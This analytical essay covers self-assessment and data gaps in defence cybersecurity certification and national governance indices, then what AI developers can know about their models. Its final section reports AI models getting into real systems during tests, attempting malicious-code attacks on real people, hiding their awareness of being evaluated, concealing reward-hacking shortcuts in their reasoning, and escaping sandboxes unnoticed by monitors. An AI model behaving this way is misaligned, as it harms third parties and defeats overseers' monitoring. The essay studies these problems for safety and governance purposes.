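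The estimates also show the limits of the argument, because a company that assesses itself still bears about two thirds of the cost, if the two figures describe similar companies. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* separates the cost of the assessment from the costs of preparing evidence and fixing security problems. Contractors were already required by their contracts to fix those problems. A company that would have done so only because an assessor was coming saves that money during the suspension, but its systems remain insecure.

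Other figures for the cost are much lower. The department had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Contractors in the CyberSheath survey spent an average of $155,204 a year on compliance, and 77% said their budgets were about right or more than enough. Nine in ten supported a legal minimum standard. But a survey of current contractors leaves out the companies that have already quit, for which the cost was most likely to be too high.

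The department asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half supported the pause, though companies facing the expense had the strongest reason to write in. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of news reports, describes internal department notes on 997 of the responses. Some complained about assessors' fees. Many others mentioned software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. The department is partly responsible for that uncertainty, because contractors said it marks sensitive information inconsistently. A company that cannot tell which files the rules cover cannot score itself accurately, and an outside assessor would have the same trouble.

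The government could estimate the share of contractors with badly inflated scores to within about 5 percentage points by giving a High assessment to 400 contractors picked at random. These assessments would cost about $47 million at the top of the department's own range. Small companies outside the sample would pay nothing extra, but each would know that it might be picked next time.

Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* reported that the department's review was due to take 60 days and that officials declined to rule out cancelling the programme afterwards. In late October a task force set out short- and medium-term steps, including clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of sensitive information and possibly a narrower second phase, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). At the end of October the suspension was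 still in force, and the department had not approved any changes or set a new date.

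## Missing and manipulated data in national governance indices

Compilers of national indices rarely leave a country out, because they usually want to cover the whole world. When a government does not return the questionnaire, they search for the answers themselves, reuse old figures or enter zeros. The country then gets a score that looks like any other country's. The Pentagon, by contrast, gives no score to a contractor without a security plan.

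### Which governments answer

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, scores governments on their commitment to cybersecurity. The questionnaire for its *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) has 83 questions about laws, emergency response teams, training and similar measures. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives the number of governments that replied. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs compares digital public services using the method described in its *E-Government Survey 2024 Technical Appendix* (2024). The World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* (2025) covers online services, digital strategies and the systems governments run on, such as payroll and tax software.

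| Index | Countries scored | Returned the questionnaire | What the compilers do about the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, 2024 | 194 | 152 (78%) | Search public sources and ask the government to check the result |
| UN DESA, 2024 | 193 | 110 (57%) | Score government websites, as for every country, and reuse earlier values where data are missing |
| World Bank, 2025 | 197 | 158 (80%) | Search public sources, partly with AI tools |

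The UN figure may be slightly too high because the published list of respondents names Estonia, Eswatini and Ethiopia twice. Without the duplicates, there are 107 countries, or 55%.

The compilers say little about why governments do not reply. UN DESA notes that fewer governments have been replying but does not explain the decline. Nicaragua asked the World Bank to leave it out. For ITU's 2024 questionnaire, 172 governments named an official to handle the response, but 20 fewer sent one in. In the 2017–18 round the difference was 35. Governments that named an official but did not reply presumably meant to, and the official may have lacked the records, the time or a minister's permission.

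The World Bank sorts countries into four groups by score. In the bottom group, 16 of the 28 countries did not answer, compared with 4 of the 80 in the top group. This link between weak governance and not answering is partly circular, because the Bank scored non-respondents on whatever its staff could find in public. Some may be in the bottom group because they did not answer.

The World Bank's label for fragile and conflict-affected countries allows a fairer test because it does not depend on the questionnaire. Of the 39 countries with that label, 12 (31%) did not take part, compared with 27 of the other 158 (17%). This fits the idea that low administrative capacity leads countries not to respond, but the difference is only a little larger than chance could produce, and more than two thirds of the fragile states did answer. The UN's list of respondents shows a similar pattern, with 14 of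 the 54 African members and 30 of the 43 European ones. Yet Somalia, Syria and Yemen replied to the UN, while the United States, France and Norway answered neither the UN nor the World Bank.

Of the 36 UN members that skipped the World Bank's survey, ten had answered the UN's, among them China, Syria and the Gambia. Those ten governments were evidently able to complete a questionnaire about digital government, so low priority or reluctance probably explains why they skipped the World Bank's survey better than inability does, although the World Bank asked for more facts about internal systems. Governments that took part in the World Bank's survey were much more likely to have answered the UN's as well (62%, against 28% of those that did not), so nonresponse is to some extent habitual.

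The Biological Weapons Convention works differently, because nobody fills the gaps in what states report. It had 190 member states in 2025, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. Each is supposed to submit a yearly declaration on matters such as its laboratories. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, describes low participation, doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, and restricted access to many of them. The convention has no inspectors who could supply the missing information. Member states discussed how to increase participation in 2012 and 2013. In 2018 the convention's small support unit used voluntary contributions to set up an electronic platform for the forms, as a member of the unit told a United Nations meeting in August 2025. The gaps are at least visible, whereas a reader of an index cannot tell from a country's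 score whether the government supplied the answers.

### How the treatment of blanks changes a score

Suppose a country answers 6 of 10 equally weighted items and averages 70 out of 100 on them, for a total of 420 points. If the compilers score the four blanks as zero, the country gets 420 ÷ 10 = 42. If they drop the blanks, it gets 420 ÷ 6 = 70. If they fill each blank with a regional average of 50, it gets (420 + 200) ÷ 10 = 62. If they reuse the country's own scores from the last edition, and those were 60 on each missing item, it gets (420 + 240) ÷ 10 = 66.

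How compilers treat blank answers can reverse a ranking. The first country scores 42 if blanks count as zero and 70 if the compilers drop them. A neighbour that answers all ten items and averages 65 is therefore 23 points ahead under the first method and 5 points behind under the second. The data alone show only that the first country's true score lies between 42, if it deserved nothing on the missing items, and 82, if it deserved full marks.

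If the government knows its true score on one of the four missing items, each method also gives it a different reason to report or withhold that score.

| Treatment of a blank | Country's score | Reporting one more item raises the score if its true value is above |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 42 | 0 |
| Regional average of 50 | 62 | 50 |
| Country's own earlier value of 60 | 66 | 60 |
| Dropped | 70 | 70 |

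A government with a true value of 30 on the item would gain 3 points by reporting it if blanks score zero. If the compilers drop blanks, it would lose almost 6 points, because its average would fall from 70 to 64. Dropping blanks encourages governments to answer only the questions they do well on. Scoring blanks as zero gives a government that knows its answers a strong reason to report them, much as suspicious buyers do for sellers in economists' models of disclosure. But it equally penalizes a government that does not know its answers and so cannot respond to the incentive.

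ITU's method comes closest to the zero rule. If a government supplies no document to support an answer and ITU's staff find nothing relevant, the recommended score for that question is zero. UN DESA mainly replaces missing values with earlier ones from a complete record, so those values don't reflect any later decline or improvement in a country's services until new data arrive.

UN DESA has also responded to missing data by dropping the measure concerned. Its telecommunications index included the number of fixed broadband subscriptions through 2022. Reliable figures became harder to collect from governments, so in 2024 UN DESA replaced that measure with the price of a connection. Countries with poor records no longer had to supply the subscription figure, but the switch accounts for part of any change in their scores between 2022 and 2024.

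### Weak records scored as weak policy

The ITU asks governments whether they run campaigns to teach people about online safety, and radio campaigns count. To get full marks, a government must submit at least one piece of evidence, such as a link, a document or a photograph. A ministry that ran a good radio campaign but kept no recording and put nothing on its website could get the same zero as one that ran no campaign, so its score for cybersecurity commitment would partly measure how well it keeps records.

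ITU scores 82 of its 83 questions and weights them differently, but if the weights were equal, each question would be worth about 1.2 points out of 100. A country that would otherwise score 90 but could not document ten measures it had in place would then score about 78 and drop from the second of ITU's five tiers to the third.

The same problem affects claims about change over time. The World Bank found that 11 countries had dropped to a lower group since 2022. Five of them had not taken part in the 2025 survey, so 13% of non-participants dropped, compared with 4% of participants. The Bank acknowledges that these five may have dropped because its staff could find no public evidence of their systems. It also reports that the gap between its top and bottom groups widened from 0.677 to 0.722, on a scale from 0 to 1. It calls this a growing digital divide, but some of the divide could be due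 to missing evidence.

The Bank checked whether non-participants distorted its averages. The average score was 0.65 for participants and 0.59 for all countries, which implies about 0.34 for non-participants. Within each of the four groups, however, leaving out non-participants changed the average by no more than 1%. This check cannot show whether a country belongs in its group, because the Bank forms the groups by score. A country that loses points for lack of evidence moves to a lower group, where its score looks normal.

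Rich countries are penalized much less for not replying. France, Norway, Taiwan and the United States did not answer the World Bank either, and all four are in its top group. They publish so much about their systems that the Bank's staff could find the evidence themselves. Not replying therefore mostly hurts governments that also publish little, which are likely to include those with the fewest staff to fill in a questionnaire.

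When the World Bank asked governments how much people used the new platforms and how well the platforms performed, only a few countries provided strong evidence. The Bank interprets this as a sign of weak monitoring, which would mean the other governments were unable to provide it. Officials may instead have had disappointing figures and withheld them.

### How compilers defend their scores

Index makers know about these problems and defend their methods in several ways. ITU's defence is that governments can correct its work. If a country does not submit a questionnaire, ITU staff fill one in from government websites and ITU's own databases, then send it to the country's representative. ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) warns that such a questionnaire "may lack data" and urges governments to check it carefully. If the government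 does not comment within two weeks, ITU scores the country on that version.

This helps governments that have time to correct a draft but not to start from a blank form, though it does little for those with nobody to read the draft. Officials also have good reason to send ITU a missing document when their country's score is too low, but they have a reason to approve a score that is too high. No other country may dispute the result, and ITU keeps the evidence confidential, so outsiders can't correct a score that is too high. The main protection is ITU's own staff, who have a lot to check. Governments submitted more than 30,000 links and 1,000 documents for the 2024 edition, according to ITU's website.

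UN DESA relies instead on researchers who know the country's language. In 2024 it used 261 online researchers, mostly volunteers, from 127 nations. Two of them separately checked each country's government websites for the same list of features, without sharing their findings with the government. If their answers differed on less than 20% of items, they tried to agree. If the difference was between 20% and 50%, both had to repeat the work, and above 50% a reviewer took over. This protects the survey from flattering self-reports, and having two researchers makes disagreement visible. The method suits a survey of websites well, but researchers could not use it to find out whether a ministry's payroll system works.

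Governments that answer the questionnaire still have an advantage, because UN DESA uses their answers when it rechecks unusual scores. A page the researchers overlooked can then be counted if the government listed its websites. A government that sent nothing depends on the researchers finding the page. In the next edition, published in November 2026, 35 countries had moved to a different group since 2024, seven of them downwards, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). One overlooked service could be enough to change the group of a country close to a boundary.

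ITU also warns that a high score does not mean a country is more secure or suffers fewer attacks, and the World Bank stresses that its index is "not a ranking". ITU stopped publishing ranks in 2024 and now places countries in tiers, partly because scores can differ by less than the likely error in the answers. Tiers exaggerate small differences less than ranks do, but a country scoring 84.9 still falls in a lower tier than one scoring 85.

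### The Doing Business rankings

The errors described so far can arise without anyone wanting a particular result, but with the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, senior people did want one. The report ranked about 190 economies every year by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Its data came largely from local lawyers, accountants and other professionals, so it was closer to an outside assessment than to self-attestation. Governments cared about the rankings because investors and newspapers did.

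In June 2020, staff reported suspicious changes to the data in the World Bank's *Doing Business* report. That August the Bank paused the report and began to review every change made after the normal data checks in the previous five editions (World Bank, *Doing Business data irregularities statement*, 2020). It published corrections in December, and in January 2021 it hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how the changes had happened. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition, and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

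China was set to rank 85th in the 2018 edition, seven places lower than the year before. In the days before publication, people at the Bank looked for ways to raise its rank, including adding data for Hong Kong, which had much better scores. When that failed, the investigators alleged, Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, became directly involved. According to Niepelt's summary of the findings, *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, staff changed China's data on starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. China was ranked 78th, the same as the year before.

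Investigators quoted in NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report* described two kinds of pressure from the Bank's leadership. Staff in the office of the president, Jim Yong Kim, pressed for changes to the method that would raise China's score, while Georgieva and an adviser pressed for changes to particular data points. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital and needed China's support.

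Devex's *The World Bank’s Doing Business scandal* quotes the report as finding that some of the changes "could be justified in light of differing expert opinions". If five lawyers disagree about how long it takes to register a company, an analyst has to choose a figure, and several choices are defensible. But the staff reopened these choices late, only for China, and with a target in mind. If they had reviewed all 190 countries as generously, others would have gained too and China might have stayed where it was. Individually defensible decisions can therefore produce a false ranking, and an auditor who checked China's figures one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

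For the 2020 edition, the Bank's corrections moved Saudi Arabia down only one place, from 62nd to 63rd. Azerbaijan moved up from 34th to 28th, because the improper changes had lowered its rank. The investigators also described a "toxic culture" and a fear of retaliation in the team, which helps explain why the 2018 changes took more than two years to become public.

Georgieva, by then the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. In October 2021 the IMF's board concluded that the information it reviewed did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. That decision concerned her conduct, and the corrected rankings still stand.

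The Bank released the investigation on 16 September 2021 and ended *Doing Business* the same day. It cited "ethical matters", including the conduct of former board officials and of current or former staff, according to *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe cites undue pressure* (2021). Paul Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition as the Bank's chief economist, felt vindicated. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he recalls his earlier concern about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

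The replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It combines expert questionnaires with company surveys, and gives countries separate scores. It omits the overall rank, which people at the Bank had tried to change in the earlier index. The Bank still has a conflict of interest because it scores the governments that own it.

### Reforms aimed at the indicator

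A government can also raise its score without asking the index maker for anything. *Doing Business* described the rules for a standard company in each country's largest business city, and in 11 large countries it added a second city. A government could speed up registration for that type of company in the cities covered. Every figure in the report would be correct, but firms elsewhere would wait as long as before.

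In 2012 Russia's president ordered the government to raise the country from 120th place in the World Bank's Doing Business index to 20th by 2018. It reached 28th in the 2020 edition. Some of the reforms probably made life easier for companies, and a target in a public ranking can prompt a slow bureaucracy to act. The order shows that the government was aiming for a higher rank, not that it gamed the index. Officials would therefore have had less reason to spend time on reforms that the index did not count.

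Current indices leave similar room for manipulation. ITU counts whether a country has a cybersecurity law, but states that it does not measure how the country applies it. It advises governments that want a higher ranking to enact measures that meet its indicators, and reports that some have written the index into their national plans. A government with no response team may set one up as a result, as ITU hopes, but another may get full marks for passing a law that nobody enforces, which would be decoupling.

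Governments also have open and legitimate influence over how ITU measures them. About 90% of the 140 experts who recommended the weights for the 2024 edition worked for governments or regulators, and member states instructed ITU to replace ranks with tiers. ITU did not show countries the weights while it was collecting their answers. That made it harder for them to concentrate on the questions with the most weight, although some of the officials answering may have been in the expert group.

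Investigators need different evidence for the two kinds of gaming. Pressure on an index maker leaves traces in its files, and the World Bank found its irregularities by examining changes made after the usual checks. The files won't reveal a reform aimed only at the indicator, because the recorded figure is true. Investigators have to measure the underlying condition another way, for instance by asking companies in several cities how long they actually waited.

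## What AI developers can and cannot know about their own models

AI developers cannot answer some questions about their own models because nobody set up the necessary record in time, much like a ministry that could have recorded its radio campaign but did not. Other questions could not be settled by any record, because nobody has yet found a method for answering them. The table sorts questions by what a developer would need to answer them.

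| What an answer needs | Example | Can a diligent developer answer it today? |
|---|---|---|
| A record | How many people can copy your model's weights? | Yes, if it stores the weights centrally and keeps access lists |
| A procedure | Which parts of your monitoring system did you try to defeat before release? | Yes, if staff wrote down what they tested |
| A measured ability | Can your model break into a company's network? | One success proves a "yes", but a "no" holds only for the methods tried |
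| Evidence of absence | Does your model have a hidden goal? | No, it can only judge how likely this is |
| Knowledge of customers' use | Has a customer used your model to plan a military strike? | Partly, where it can see the use |

In Dye's model of disclosure, a company's silence looks worse the more likely the company is to know the answer. A developer is more likely to know who is on its access lists than whether its model has hidden goals, so it should lose more credit for leaving a question about access lists blank. A flat "no" to a question about hidden goals deserves more suspicion than a blank.

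### Records and procedures

A company can search its own records and still get the answer wrong. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have gone online. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the omission to the number of transcripts and the wish to disclose quickly, which had led the company to rely on an AI agent for the search.

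Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test the search well. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Claude was also looking for misconduct by other versions of Claude, and might share their blind spots.

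The first answer, "three", was a mistake. Anthropic had the records and reported what it had found, so it was neither unable to answer nor withholding the answer. Staff discovered the error because an outsider had asked for the files.

Answers to questions about procedures can be wrong when the person writing them did not run the test. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Three days later it corrected a passage about red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a safeguard. The testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The correction presumably took only days because somebody at the company had known this all along.

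### Measured abilities

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra maths problems to solve without writing out any working. The model solved problems that would take a strong maths competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had solved only those that would take six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

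Failure is harder to interpret. Suppose a model fails at a task 300 times in a row. If its chance of success were 1% per attempt, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so testers can be fairly confident that the chance is below 1%. But a chance just under 1% would still produce nearly 10,000 successes if customers made a million attempts. The 1% limit also applies only to the tools and instructions the testers used, and someone with better ones may succeed.

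Testers can also miss cases of the behavior they are looking for. When UK AISI used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated on its tests, it checked the monitor against examples staff had found by hand. It still described the rates as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cases.

### Asking the staff

A developer runs out of useful tests when its models pass nearly all of them. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had outgrown most of its tests for one of the abilities that worries safety researchers most, doing AI research without people, which could speed up AI development beyond anyone's control. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, a level of ability that it called ASL-4 and that would have required stronger safeguards. Anthropic had already listed an "internal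 model use survey" among its autonomy evaluations for the previous model, Opus 4.5.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that the survey was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and that staff were told in its opening that it would be one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was whether the model could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in that time. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

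Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic contacted the five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, as Anthropic told METR. METR called the statement about the participants inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

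METR objected mainly to the answer options. If all 16 employees had put the chance of reaching the threshold within three months at 40%, all would have ticked "unlikely", even though that is not a low risk. METR proposed adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording and a description of how long each respondent had used the model. It doubted that employees could judge the model's effect on their work, partly because developers in its own trial had believed that AI sped them up when it had slowed them down.

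The follow-up could only move the result toward lower risk, because Anthropic asked the five people whose answers implied more risk what they had meant but apparently did not ask the other eleven. If some of those eleven had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although METR received only summaries of the conversations. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who pointed to the potential for groupthink and social pressure and agreed with another critic that the process looked "flimsy".

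There is still a case for asking staff, because people who work with a model every day see it fail at things that no test covers, and outsiders cannot easily learn what an entry-level job at Anthropic involves. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, and Anthropic's answer was probably right, but the survey could not have shown that. METR based its view on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a key field, and it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

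Similar doubts arose when Anthropic surveyed staff about how much more productive its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, urged the company to state its own view using a precise definition of the speed-up. It said Anthropic could reasonably leave out such surveys if it thought they revealed little. Redwood Research would ideally like a third party to question employees and managers.

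By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged the risk from automated AI research to be low. It described the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and its effect on the pace of research as in line with existing trends. METR's tests supported this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly reports that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end and had automated some parts of the work while people stayed involved.

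Outsiders who try to assess a model's capabilities still need the developer's help. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results testers can verify. It based this mainly on one programming task and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

### Why clean tests do not prove absence

An absence claim is a claim that a model lacks some property, such as a hidden goal or a dangerous ability. Tests alone cannot prove such a claim, because a model that hides a goal during every test produces the same results as a model without one.

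How much a clean record should reassure a developer can be calculated. Suppose that before testing it sees a 10% chance that its model has a hidden goal. A model without one always passes. Let h be the chance that a model with one also gets through every test undetected. After a clean set of tests:

P(hidden goal | clean tests) = 0.1h ÷ (0.1h + 0.9)

| Chance that a hidden goal escapes every test (h) | Chance of a hidden goal after clean tests |
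|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

The tests have cut the risk by nearly nine tenths if h is 10% but not at all if h is 100%, and the test results look the same in both cases. More tests lower h only if they create new chances to expose the model, so a thousand more that it recognises as easily as the earlier ones would add little.

Researchers can estimate h by training models to have a hidden goal and seeing how often testers find it. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at UK AISI, gave the personal view that testers can usually find such goals today, at least when the model is aware of them. Taylor added that finding them may be easier now than it will be later, because more capable models could be better at subverting oversight. Goals that arise by accident in training might also be harder to find than ones researchers planted.

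*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) reports no confirmed case of any of four models sabotaging safety research. UK AISI later tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 and saw neither attempt sabotage spontaneously. But it wrote that this was "not sufficient to conclude that models will never undermine safety work", because the models might have recognised the test and behaved differently, and because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

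When Anthropic claims that a problem is absent, it states the claim as a likelihood. Its *Risk Report* (2026) says that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means that a model pursues ends its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases this on four arguments, which draw on its experience with earlier models, its deliberate attempts to train bad ones, the way it trained the current ones and its assessment of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" if they are largely independent, but they may not be, because earlier and current models may both have looked safe by recognising the tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

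In September the company raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosed cybersecurity incidents.

### The argument for looking inside models

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators are relying on tests to support claims that tests cannot support. The position paper, published in May 2026, comes from Lexsi Labs, an interpretability company. Lexsi has a commercial interest in the conclusion because such companies develop ways to examine how models work internally. The central point does not depend on that interest, because a model that successfully hides a problem and a model without one produce the same test record.

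They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if what testers observed does not support what the developer asserts. A fragile claim may still be true. They think tests alone can show that a model has an ability and can establish limits on its bias or on how far its performance drops in unusual conditions, but cannot show that it has no hidden goals or does not deceive.

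Defenders of testing reply that good tests, combined with a structured argument for safety, give regulators probabilities they can act on, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu agree for claims that break down into testable parts, but they argue that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, whereas nobody can yet set such limits for an advanced AI model. Testing can still answer many of the questions on a compliance form. For example, a buyer can check whether a chatbot refuses to give out customers' addresses by making thousands of varied attempts to extract one, without needing a theory of the chatbot's goals.

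For the remaining questions, Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to estimate, for example, whether its answer is deceptive. In one study they cite, probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That would be much better than reading the answers alone, but a developer would still struggle to act on the results if deception were rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of them would also flag 999 honest responses, so fewer than one in ten flagged responses would be deceptive.

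A probe also learns from examples researchers have already labelled as deceptive, so it might miss kinds of deception they did not think of. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could also become fragile, because a probe could give reproducible results while measuring something irrelevant to safety. They would therefore require three kinds of evidence to agree: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

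The trial they propose is more modest than their argument. A developer would have to make a claim that an outsider can check on a set of examples, such as that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. The trial excludes claims that cannot be checked this way, which seem to include "this model has no hidden goal". Even a successful trial would strengthen claims that tests already support fairly well and leave the hardest ones open. They also acknowledge that some of the methods are not yet practical for the largest models in secure conditions.

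Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden goals before release without looking inside models, or if trials showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed tests at telling good models from sophisticated bad ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. It makes claims that a model does not misbehave harder to support, because a model that would misbehave elsewhere could behave well during tests. In 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

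The figure shows that the developer cannot assume the model behaved as it would have unobserved. But the model may have considered the possibility of a test without believing it, and the figure does not show that it behaved any better as a result. Because every run was a test, the figure also does not measure how often the model wonders the same thing in ordinary use. If that rate were also 96%, the model's conduct in tests might be a fair guide to its conduct elsewhere. If it were 5%, the model could tell tests from ordinary use well enough to behave differently.

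A model's written reasoning does not show everything it recognises. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American policy institute IAPS, reports that UK AISI tested Opus 4.6 and found that it correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A developer that counted only what the models wrote would have concluded that awareness was falling, when it had risen.

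Anthropic tries to get around this by examining signals inside the model. It reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test in a way connected to a concrete choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. UK AISI's 96% is consistent with the 43%, since only Anthropic's measure is limited to cases where awareness shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore cannot tell how far to discount the rest of the results.

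Without such an estimate, people who have seen similar evidence can reach different conclusions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that an earlier model, Mythos 5, was the most aggressive they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. A developer may therefore sincerely report an improvement when its models have actually become better at spotting evaluations.

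More realistic tests might help. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on the internal signals of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. The probes could separate test prompts from real ones and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model already represented those tests as artificial. Developers could use such a probe to discard the least convincing scenarios. But Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects awareness of being tested to become harder to detect as models become more capable.

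A model's belief that it is being tested does not excuse bad behaviour. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task by getting malicious code into software. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test shows little, but an attack is informative because it shows that the model may act dangerously on a suspicion that can be wrong.

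### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write while working, but training can make that text misleading, as Google discovered by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well on a task without doing it properly. The penalty was meant for the model's solutions but mistakenly also covered its written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning. Yet signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

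Combining these figures gives a rough picture of the change, if the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Shortcut-related words in its reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

The number of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. The number it mentioned fell by only about 10%, so most of the 61% fall in shortcut-related words must have come from the model using fewer of them for each shortcut it mentioned. A developer that measured shortcuts by searching the reasoning for these words would have reported a large improvement in good faith while the problem was getting worse. Google could detect this because it also examined the solutions.

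In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. But this was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

UK AISI's results suggest that monitoring is becoming harder even without such accidents. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's December post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Recent models are better than older ones at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

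In another experiment, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so if it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. UK AISI tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

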